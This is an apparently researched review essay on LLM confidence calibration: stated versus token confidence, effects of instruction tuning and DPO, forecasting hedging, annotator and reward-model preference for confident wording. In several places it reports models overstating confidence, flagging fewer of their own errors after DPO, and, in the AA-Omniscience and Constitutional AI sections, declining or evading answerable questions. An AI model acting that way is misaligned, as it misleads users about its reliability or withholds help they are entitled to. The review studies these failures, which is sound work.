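*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, in the instruction-tuned models it tests, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence on the same questions. Stated confidence was therefore the more overconfident of the two, unlike in the 2023 results for larger chat models. Small changes in the prompt's wording could also stop a model from giving a usable number. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence on fewer than 5% of the items in three of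 five datasets.

A model can have information about whether its answer is correct even when its stated confidence barely varies. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the spread of its first-token probabilities and 0.837 for a probe of its internal activations.

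Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence that matched how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The planned version failed because it used only questions on which the most common answer was right, so the training data included almost no examples of low confidence. An unplanned second attempt included the other questions and raised AUROC to 0.774 on new questions. The model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. Answers given at 5% were right 22% of the time and those at 95% were right 77% of the time, which corresponds to a resolution of about 0.075. But the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

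Larger models do somewhat better. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) tests 20 models that rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 97.7% of the half it was most confident about. Its ratings were useful but far from perfect at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.717.

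### Before and after instruction tuning

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared stated confidence in base and tuned models. They used token probabilities to pick each model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model in a second prompt how likely that answer was to be correct. The tests covered school science (ARC-Easy), academic subjects (MMLU) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). Each cell below gives the base model's figure first, then the tuned model's.

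| Model and test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Easy | 81%, 82% | 50%, 60% | 0.353, 0.228 | 0.069, 0.113 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 72%, 72% | 60%, 69% | 0.408, 0.298 | 0.044, 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA | 85%, 83% | 27%, 39% | 0.591, 0.470 | 0.016, 0.127 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | 80%, 83% | 77%, 94% | 0.108, 0.119 | 0.084, 0.102 |
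| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 60%, 60% | 85%, 92% | 0.366, 0.354 | 0.012, 0.223 |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 57%, 69% | 48%, 92% | 0.249, 0.276 | 0.051, 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 82%, 82% | 49%, 90% | 0.330, 0.085 | 0.080, 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64%, 68% | 48%, 92% | 0.166, 0.237 | 0.005, 0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 71%, 76% | 47%, 91% | 0.240, 0.159 | 0.077, 0.115 |

Tuning raised average stated confidence in all nine cases, as the overclaiming hypothesis predicts. Token confidence became less well calibrated in all nine, but stated confidence became better calibrated in six. Someone who looked only at stated confidence might conclude that tuning had taught the models to judge their own answers.

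The Llama results suggest that tuning simply replaced one nearly constant average confidence with another. The base model's average was 47% to 49% on all three tests, and the tuned model's was 90% to 92%, even though the tuned model's accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. The new average happened to be closer to the model's accuracy than the old one on ARC-Easy and CommonsenseQA, and further from it on MMLU. Both before and after tuning, Qwen was least confident on CommonsenseQA, the test on which it was most accurate.

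These are averages, so within a test, confidence could still be higher on the questions a model answers correctly. Proskurina and colleagues don't report AUROC or resolution, which would show whether it was. Like most such comparisons, theirs also doesn't separate preference training from the rest of post-training.

The effect of tuning also depends on the type of question. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*. On multiple-choice questions, tuning worsened the calibration of many measures based on token probabilities, but some measures improved when the models answered in their own words.

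### Do models admit fewer errors after DPO?

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) tested preference training more directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct to solve GSM8K problems, then check each of its answers and end with a verdict of pass or fail. They trained one copy with DPO to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones, and another to prefer correct verdicts over incorrect ones.

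Before preference optimization, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors. The two copies trained this way flagged 44.7% and 46.3% of theirs. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference optimization made the model more confident in its outputs.

A model that flags less often may be worse at spotting its errors or just more reluctant to say "fail". How often it flags correct answers helps to separate these explanations. The counts below follow from the reported percentages and sample sizes, and the last column applies Murphy's resolution formula to the verdicts.

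| Version | Accuracy | Errors flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of base-rate uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 40 of 59 | 39 of 291 | 24% |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 21 of 47 | 31 of 303 | 11% |
| DPO on verdicts | 83.6% | 19 of 41 | 9 of 209 | 24% |

The copy trained on verdicts missed more errors but raised far fewer false alarms. When it flagged an answer, the answer was wrong 68% of the time, compared with 51% before training. Its verdicts were about as informative as before, so training seems mainly to have raised the threshold for saying "fail". The copy trained on solutions also flagged fewer errors, but its false alarms fell much less, and its verdicts lost about half their resolution. This looks like a real loss of information, though part of the drop may be because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

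These results are uncertain because they rest on so few errors. The first drop in the share of errors flagged, from 67.8% to 44.7%, has a rough 95% range of 5 to 42 percentage points. Meta had also already post-trained the starting model. Because the preferred answers were the correct ones, the experiment tests DPO as a training method but not the effect of human preferences.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

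Whether a model appears to hedge or overclaim also depends on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) designed LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the task the same. They told a model a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked it to guess the age at death and state the probability that its guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the correct confidence is known.

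The researchers registered their plan in advance and tested 11 models. For the 1-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Between these two extremes, the true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. On average, stated confidence moved in the right direction but not far enough, as it did for the shrunk version of the model in the earlier example.

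This pattern fits neither rival hypothesis on its own. The models would look overconfident if tested only on hard questions and underconfident if tested only on easy ones. Across the study's six question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%, yet most models were underconfident on SciQ's science questions and on SAT reading questions.

Michael and colleagues explain the pattern the way psychologists explain a similar one in people. Confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does, so accuracy drops faster when questions get harder. They also mention that RLHF might raise stated confidence if users prefer assurance, but their experiment doesn't test this.

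Models differed widely around these averages. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence on LifeEval was 80%, against a true probability of 53%. Its stated confidence hardly changed as questions became harder, so its overconfidence grew almost one for one with difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. They also gave more precise numbers, choosing a multiple of 5% in 61% of their replies, while the chat models did so in 91%.

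Trained models therefore don't always give high round numbers when asked for their confidence. But the two groups differ in size and age as well as in training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the difference. LifeEval is also unusually favourable to models that can reason, because they can work out the answer from mortality statistics. They can't estimate their chance of being right about an obscure fact in the same way.

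### Declining to answer

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions on more than 40 topics. It scores each model on an index from −100 to 100 that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including those where the model declined.

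In late 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index with a score of 54. Two Anthropic models followed, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate.

Fable came third on the index even though it had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined only about 10%. Carbon was not among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which got 66% right. By the same arithmetic, Carbon got at most about 12% wrong and declined at least 22%. Carbon scored higher because it guessed less, even though Fable could apparently answer more of the questions correctly.

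A low rate may still reflect caution more than self-knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On one version of the list, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The rate doesn't measure how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly. On the estimate above, Carbon declined at least 22% of the questions. Its refusals were very informative if it would have got almost none of those right, but if it would have got half of them right, it was withholding a great deal of knowledge. Making the model answer the questions it had declined would show which is closer to the truth, just as the false alarms did for the DPO verdicts.

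The differences between leading models also can't be attributed to preference training. These models differ in their pretraining data, size, reasoning training and what their developers taught them about when to decline. Preference training could have made one model decline more often and another less often, or had little effect on either. Artificial Analysis tests only finished models, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

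## Does preference or safety training make models hedge?

Most of the quantitative evidence for the hedging hypothesis comes from forecasts of real events. A forecast reveals more than a refusal to answer because the model has to give a probability, which researchers can score once the outcome is known.

### A guess about GPT-4

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a forecasting system around GPT-4. The system searched for news articles, summarised them and made six forecasts for each question, three of them with a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for forecasting. It then combined the six using a trimmed mean, which discounts outlying values. The researchers compared the combined forecasts with those of the crowd on sites such as Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices serve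 as probabilities. On 914 test questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd.

The hedging claim comes from a separate set of validation questions. When the crowd was unsure, with a forecast between 30% and 70%, the system's Brier score was 0.199 and the crowd's was 0.246 (lower is better). When the crowd was nearly certain, the system did worse than the crowd, probably because it rarely gave low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues hypothesised that safety training had taught the model to hedge. They reported that on questions where the crowd was within 5 points of 0% or 100%, the system's accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. It is unclear what the accuracy was higher than, but it can hardly be the crowd's, since a calibrated crowd is right at least 95% of the time on such questions. The system also improved more slowly than the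 crowd as events drew near, which is what would happen if it kept hedging while the evidence became decisive.

They did not test this explanation. All 14 models they evaluated were instruction-tuned, so they had no base model to compare them with. The system's advantage over the crowd on uncertain questions also nearly vanished on the test set, where the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240.

A forecaster who knows less than the crowd should give less extreme probabilities. Forecasts are hedged only if they are less extreme than the forecaster's own evidence warrants, which would appear as underconfidence on a calibration plot. Halawi and colleagues found some underconfidence near 0% and 100%, but they describe the system as well calibrated overall, and standard recalibration didn't improve its score. This makes heavy hedging unlikely, because recalibration can undo any hedging that preserves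 the order of the forecasts.

The system's design could also explain some of the hedging. It prompted GPT-4 to argue both sides and then check whether it was over- or underconfident. The fine-tuning examples included only forecasts that had beaten the crowd. If the crowd gives an event 3% and it doesn't happen, a forecast beats the crowd only if it is below 3%. Questions on which the crowd was confident and right would therefore have supplied few examples, so the fine-tuned model had little chance to learn when near-certainty is appropriate.

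### Why averages need a push outward

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) made the claim more firmly in *AIA Forecaster*. They write that language models hedge towards 50%, probably because of RLHF, and that a forecast that should be 85% may come out as 60%. They work at a research lab of the investment firm Bridgewater, and their system combines ten forecasts from OpenAI's o3 model, each based on its own searches.

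Their remedy is a form of Platt scaling that multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by √3, or about 1.73. This turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 95% into 99%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, it improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The correction preserves the order of the forecasts, so the whole gain comes from lower calibration error, which shows that the averages were too close to 50%.

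But the average of several forecasts is often too close to 50%, even when no individual forecast is. Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds and three analysts each find an independent clue that would alone justify a forecast of 70%. Someone with all three clues would multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, or a probability of about 93%. The average forecast is still 70%, although each analyst reported what their own evidence warranted.

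The other reason is that random error has more room to move a forecast towards 50% than away from it when the forecast is near 0% or 100%. If two runs of a model give 99% and 80%, averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 95%, but averaging the probabilities directly gives only 89.5%.

Human forecasts provide a comparison without RLHF. Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The correction improved these forecasts too, and the best multiplier was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system. An 80% forecast becomes 92% with the human multiplier and 96% with the system's, so a group of skilled humans also needed most of the correction that the system needed.

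The remaining difference could be hedging by the model, but the data are weak evidence for that. Fitting the correction to the benchmark improved the system's score only from 0.1076 to 0.1071, so multipliers near 2 all perform about equally well. The two groups also aren't strictly comparable. Humans differ more in what they know than ten runs of one model do, so their combined forecast should need a larger correction. On the other hand, the system used averages, and random error affects averages more than medians.

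Hedging as strong as in the 85% example couldn't be typical either, because turning 60% back into 85% takes a multiplier of 4.3, far above the best-fitting value. The paper's examples are milder. In one, o3 estimated the chance that César Cielo's world record for the 50-metre freestyle would survive from 21 July to 20 August 2024. It worked out from the record's age that the chance of survival in any one week was over 99%, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The 97% forecast was reasonable, even though the change looks like hedging and the record survived, because the month included the Paris Olympics, when swimming records are more likely than usual to fall.

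### The same correction on single forecasts

A year later, the same lab found that the correction made a newer model's forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and 1,587 more recent ForecastBench questions. Multiplying the model's log-odds by √3 raised its Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The prompt had warned the model that scoring would penalise overconfidence, which if anything should have encouraged it to hedge.

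This isn't a clean reversal, because the model, the questions and the number of runs had all changed. The baseline score of 0.1517 comes from a single run, whereas the 2025 correction adjusted averages of ten. If averaging causes most of the hedging, a single forecast shouldn't need the correction.

Random error can even make single forecasts too extreme. Some of a model's highest forecasts are high only by chance, and those events then happen less often than forecast. Yuan and colleagues found that averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1417. The average of k independent runs has an expected Brier score of B + v/k, where v is the variance of a single run around the model's long-run average and B is the Brier score of that average. The drop of 0.0100 is therefore nine-tenths of v, so v is about 0.011. This means a single forecast typically differed from the model's long-run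 average by about 10 percentage points, and a correction that spreads the forecasts farther apart also enlarges this error.

GPT-5.1 could still be hedging despite this result. Moving a forecast from p to q lowers the expected Brier score only if the event's true frequency is closer to q than to p. With a multiplier of √3, adjusting 80% forecasts would help only if those events happened more than 86% of the time. If they happened 83% of the time, the model would be slightly underconfident, but the adjustment would still worsen its expected score. A smaller adjustment might have helped, but the study used only the fixed multiplier.

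### Repairable error and missing information

Single forecasts can be overconfident. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked several post-trained models to state probabilities for 1,614 events on Metaculus and Polymarket. The forecasts were too extreme, so they needed the opposite correction from Bridgewater's. The researchers fitted Platt scaling to earlier questions and let the data determine the direction of the correction. They also trained a small language model on past outcomes and human forecasts to revise each forecast after reading the question. AUROC here measures how well the forecasts rank events that happened above events that didn't.

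| Forecasts | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, as stated | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, revised by the small model | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

Platt scaling removed two-thirds of the expected calibration error (ECE) and did not change AUROC. It closed only a fifth of the gap in Brier score between Claude and the crowd. After the correction, Claude was better calibrated than the crowd by ECE, but its Brier score was still twice as high. Almost all of the remaining gap was due to information missing from Claude's forecasts. The small model recovered a little of that information because it took the question as input as well as the forecast.

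Training may not have destroyed that information. The crowd could follow the news, but the models' knowledge ended before the test period and the researchers only prompted them. A low AUROC on future events may therefore mean only that a model hasn't seen the relevant facts.

The correction also failed on other questions. On 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, the Platt scaling fitted to the first two sites worsened Qwen3-32B's Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251 and its ECE from 0.097 to 0.148. Even a correction for overconfidence therefore holds only for questions like those used to fit it, whereas one correction should work everywhere if post-training pulled every forecast towards the middle by a fixed amount.

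Newer models can be overconfident too. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 were overconfident in their high-confidence forecasts on 126 Polymarket questions. Of the market's own forecasts, 45% were above 80% confidence, and 95% of those were correct.

The best recent evidence of hedging comes from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which gave models both news sources and current market prices. Most models' forecasts were close to the market price but less extreme. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a near-certain forecast even when the market price was close to 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4 also tended to avoid forecasts that high. A model is hedging in the ordinary sense if it sees a price of 98% and answers 90% without contrary evidence.

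However, this comparison covers only outcomes that came true, so any forecaster who goes below a high market price looks too cautious. Going below the price would have helped whenever a near-certain favourite lost. A fair test would also include outcomes that did not come true and check how often events happened at each forecast level. Claude Sonnet 4 looks too cautious in this study but overconfident in the one by Dai and colleagues. How cautious a model looks seems to depend on what is in the prompt and what the model is compared with, as well as on its training.

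### Models that call most events unlikely

A forecaster can also hedge towards the base rate instead of towards 50%. Most questions on forecasting sites ask whether something specific will happen by a deadline, and the answer is usually no, so a model that gives every question a low probability can get a respectable Brier score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which draws 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets, therefore compares each model with a forecast that always gives the base rate.

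Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, suspected such a shortcut in Google's PaLM 2. They had it forecast 78 events from a prediction market run among Google employees. With a basic prompt it beat the market, but more elaborate prompts based on the habits of superforecasters made its forecasts worse. They then separately scored the events that happened and the events that didn't, and averaged the two scores with equal weight. The last row below adds a forecaster who always gives the base rate, which the other scores imply was about 26%.

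| Forecaster | Brier, events that happened | Brier, events that didn't | Brier, all events | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human market | 0.259 | 0.090 | 0.133 | 0.175 |
| PaLM 2, basic prompt | 0.341 | 0.050 | 0.122 | 0.196 |
| Always 26% | 0.553 | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.309 |

The humans do better when both outcomes count equally. But PaLM 2 scored 0.122, better than the 0.191 it would have scored by always giving the base rate, so its forecasts must have distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Pratt and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that PaLM 2 did well because it tends to give low probabilities, not because it can forecast.

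The equal-weight average isn't a proper score for these events, because it counts each event that happened almost three times as heavily as each one that didn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 26% chance does best under it by reporting 50%. This scoring rewards forecasts above the base rate, and the human market's average forecast was 33%, well above it.

Another test gives better evidence of the suspected bias. The researchers reworded every event as its opposite, such as a candidate *not* becoming president. PaLM 2 gave the original events 25% on average and their opposites 60%. These should add up to 100% but come to about 86%. So the model tended towards low probabilities with either wording, and on the original wording this happened to bring its average close to the true rate. Asking for a rationale before the forecast raised its probabilities, which may be why the elaborate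 prompts did worse. Nothing in the experiment connects the bias to preference training.

### Base models and their chat versions

A study could test whether post-training causes hedging by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same questions and news, taking one forecast per question from each, and comparing their calibration and resolution once the outcomes are known. No published study appears to have done this for real future events.

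The closest available evidence with known outcomes is Cruz and colleagues' comparison of income predictions. Tuning made the probabilities more extreme, which points against hedging. But these were token probabilities, and the forecasts a model states could behave differently.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) compared stated probabilities in eleven matched pairs of base and chat models. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. They defined skew as the sum of the two percentages minus 100, so a model that gives 70% to success and 40% to failure has a skew of +10. They interpreted a positive skew as optimism.

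Post-training made all five Qwen models less optimistic, by 6 to 16 points, and all four Llama models more optimistic, by 15 to 41 points. If RLHF generally made models more cautious, that wouldn't explain the difference between the families, although it might still be true alongside another cause.

Skew can't detect hedging directly. A model that answered 50% to everything would have a skew of zero and look perfectly balanced. Cho and Koshiyama also excluded answers of exactly 50%, the most hedged answers possible, because some models used them as a way of refusing. The forecasts can't be scored against outcomes because the scenarios are invented. A proper comparison is also difficult because base models often don't give a readable answer. In this study, the Llama 3.1 base models gave one only about 60% of the time, and one Mistral base model only 11%. Reading the probabilities of "yes"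 and "no" directly would avoid this problem.

Developers have also trained some recent forecasting models on resolved events, which directly affects how bold their forecasts are, so these models provide little evidence about the effect of preference training.

### Noncommittal prose

The evidence that safety training encourages hedging is stronger for prose than for numbers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that was trained on human preferences to be helpful and harmless, and that often gave evasive answers to controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers traced this to their raters, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. In the new work, they asked raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and trained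 a model that explained its objections instead of evading.

The cause is much clearer here than in the forecasting studies, because the researchers knew what the raters had rewarded. But the evasion was about whether to engage with a request. A model that won't discuss a sensitive subject may still give a bold forecast of an election, and its refusal doesn't show how likely it thinks any claim is. InstructGPT's vague opening about the cannonball and the pumpkin is closer to hedging about facts, but it is only one example.

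Developers have since written guidelines against needless hedging. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, appeared in May 2024. It ranked a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore makes a right answer worse but a wrong answer better. The ranking doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, so it can't determine how sure a model should be before it answers without hedging.

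Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people as a failure of honesty, and says Claude should avoid unnecessary caveats. It also says Claude should by default keep its own opinions on divisive political questions to itself, so some noncommittal answers are intended.

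These documents state aims that a model may not meet, but they affect how far the older evidence applies to newer models. In 2023, before either document appeared, OpenAI released the GPT-4 versions that Halawi and colleagues used. Even if safety training made those models hedge, developers may have rewarded different behavior in later models.

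## Do raters and reward models favour confident answers?

The overclaiming hypothesis assumes that raters prefer confident answers, while the hedging hypothesis assumes the opposite. Researchers have studied raters' preferences using annotators' recorded choices, users' reactions to confident wording, and scores from reward models and language-model judges. Most of the evidence supports the overclaiming hypothesis, though annotators seem to dislike doubt more than they like certainty.

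### What annotators reward

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four sets of comparisons used to train an open reward model. They searched the texts for "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain", and "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators mildly preferred plain statements with neither kind of marker.

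These differences are small and may not reflect bias, because answers with weakeners may be worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to express their certainty on MMLU questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%. If the markers in the comparison data tracked accuracy similarly, an annotator who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected answers with weakeners more often.

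Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, then had them summarise news, describe products and explain how to do things. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the same texts themselves, which let them separate tone from accuracy.

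| Tone | Texts in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive texts contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked errors in them only a third as often. If every error they marked was real, they caught roughly 57% of the errors in cautious texts and 9% of those in assertive texts. The researchers' figures rest on only 50 to 60 texts per tone, so these rates are rough, but the gap is large. (The cautious texts had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The table leaves out refusals.)

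Other crowdworkers rated the texts' overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the texts sounded. Assertiveness may not have caused the high ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models differ in many ways besides RLHF.

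### How users act on confident wording

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to these markers, using a trivia game about obscure capital cities. Participants saw a question and the start of an AI agent's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90% of both plain answers and answers with strengtheners, but about 10% of answers with weakeners. A model whose training favours plain statements will therefore sound sure to users even if it never claims to be certain.

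In later versions of the game, participants saw full answers and learned whether they had chosen well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking it up. When strengtheners always came with right answers and weakeners with wrong ones, participants used the markers almost perfectly after about 20 rounds. In another version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded. Participants averaged 76% in those rounds and 86% in the remaining 30, even though the markers were reliable by then. When the five misleading answers were instead right but hedged, participants averaged 66% early on and then 98%. In this game, then, confident wrong answers hurt performance for longer than hedged right ones. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth.

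In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese played a similar game without feedback, with 45 participants per language pair. They relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The researchers multiplied these rates by how often each model's strongly worded MMLU answers were wrong, to estimate how often a user would rely on a confident mistake. The estimates were 7% in English and 12% in Japanese for GPT-4o, and 25% and 55% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this gave users little protection because participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese.

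These estimates count the mistakes that users accept but not the right answers they gain. In English, 89% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right, so relying on them was reasonable unless a mistake did about eight times as much harm as a right answer did good. Llama 3.1 8B is a clearer case of overclaiming, because its strongly worded German answers were wrong 77% of the time. Its accuracy was also about the same whether it worded answers strongly or weakly, so even users who tracked its accuracy would have learned little from its wording.

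### Uncertain advisers and uncertain advice

Psychologists studied people's preference for confident human advisers long before chatbots existed. Keren and Teigen (2001), in *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?*, found that lay people preferred more definite predictions. This may be partly because definite predictions are easier to act on.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found across 11 studies with 4,806 participants that people rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure". But people did not mark advisers down for uncertain advice, whether it was a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice expressed uncertainty. However, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*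 reports that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

A second series of experiments measured whether people follow such advice when money is at stake. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, had 17,615 participants predict quantities such as the points scored in a football game. Participants then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a confidence interval. In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed the advice more often when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

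Raters who penalise "I'm not sure, maybe" might still accept "about 70%". Zhou and colleagues' weakeners were mostly of the first kind. It is unclear how far this applies to factual questions. A 70% chance of rain describes the weather, but a 70% chance that Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu can only describe what the speaker knows, so raters may read it as another way of saying "not sure".

People also judge advisers differently once they can see who was right. Gaertig and Simmons note that earlier studies found a preference for overconfident advisers when people couldn't easily get feedback on accuracy. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 258 participants read a financial adviser's forecast and then learned what happened to the stock. They rated the adviser's credibility at 7.0 on average if the likelier outcome occurred and 3.9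 if it didn't. Such feedback makes advisers who bluff less credible, but it can also do this to honest ones, because a perfectly calibrated adviser who says 70% will still look wrong three times in ten.

### How reward models score confidence

A reward model can exaggerate its annotators' preferences. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capitals, together with answer openings that were plain, expressed certainty (strengtheners) or expressed uncertainty (weakeners). Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain openings and weakeners implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. In the reward model's training data, however, annotators preferred weakened texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the annotators' texts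 also differed in content, which would have hidden some of the weakeners' effect.

Training seems to pass this bias on. Zhou and colleagues compared a base version of GPT-3 with one given supervised tuning and one trained with RLHF. The first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version did the reverse.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested reward models with numbers instead of phrases. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer is known to be better, and added a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to each answer. When two copies of the same good answer differed only in this number, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the more confident copy higher 97% of the time. With two copies of the same bad answer, it did so 87% of the time. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM chose the worse answer in 8% of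 pairs. This rose to 59% when the better answer came with low confidence and the worse one with high confidence.

This bias could arise even if human raters don't prefer confident answers. Leng and colleagues point out that ordinary preference data rarely includes confidence scores, so the reward model had to extrapolate and may have treated "Confidence: 9" much like a favourable rating. The bias was also much weaker in Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a DPO-trained model whose probabilities can serve as a reward. That model favoured the more confident copy only about 60% of the time.

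The researchers tried two ways to remove the bias during training with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. One trains the reward model further on copies of good and bad answers with high and low confidence, using the loss

−ln σ(R(good, high) − R(good, low)) − ln σ(R(bad, low) − R(bad, high)),

where R is the reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This teaches the reward model to favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones.

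The other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, obtains the score r for the remaining answer, and computes

reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where m is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average ends up 2 points above it with full confidence, but only level with it with zero confidence. An answer that scores 1 point below average ends up 2 points below it with full confidence, and level with it with zero confidence.

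Leng and colleagues applied these methods to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B after supervised tuning. They tested each model on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows their reported results, averaged over all 24 combinations.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 56.7% | 0.378 | 0.560 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.4% | 0.362 | 0.555 |
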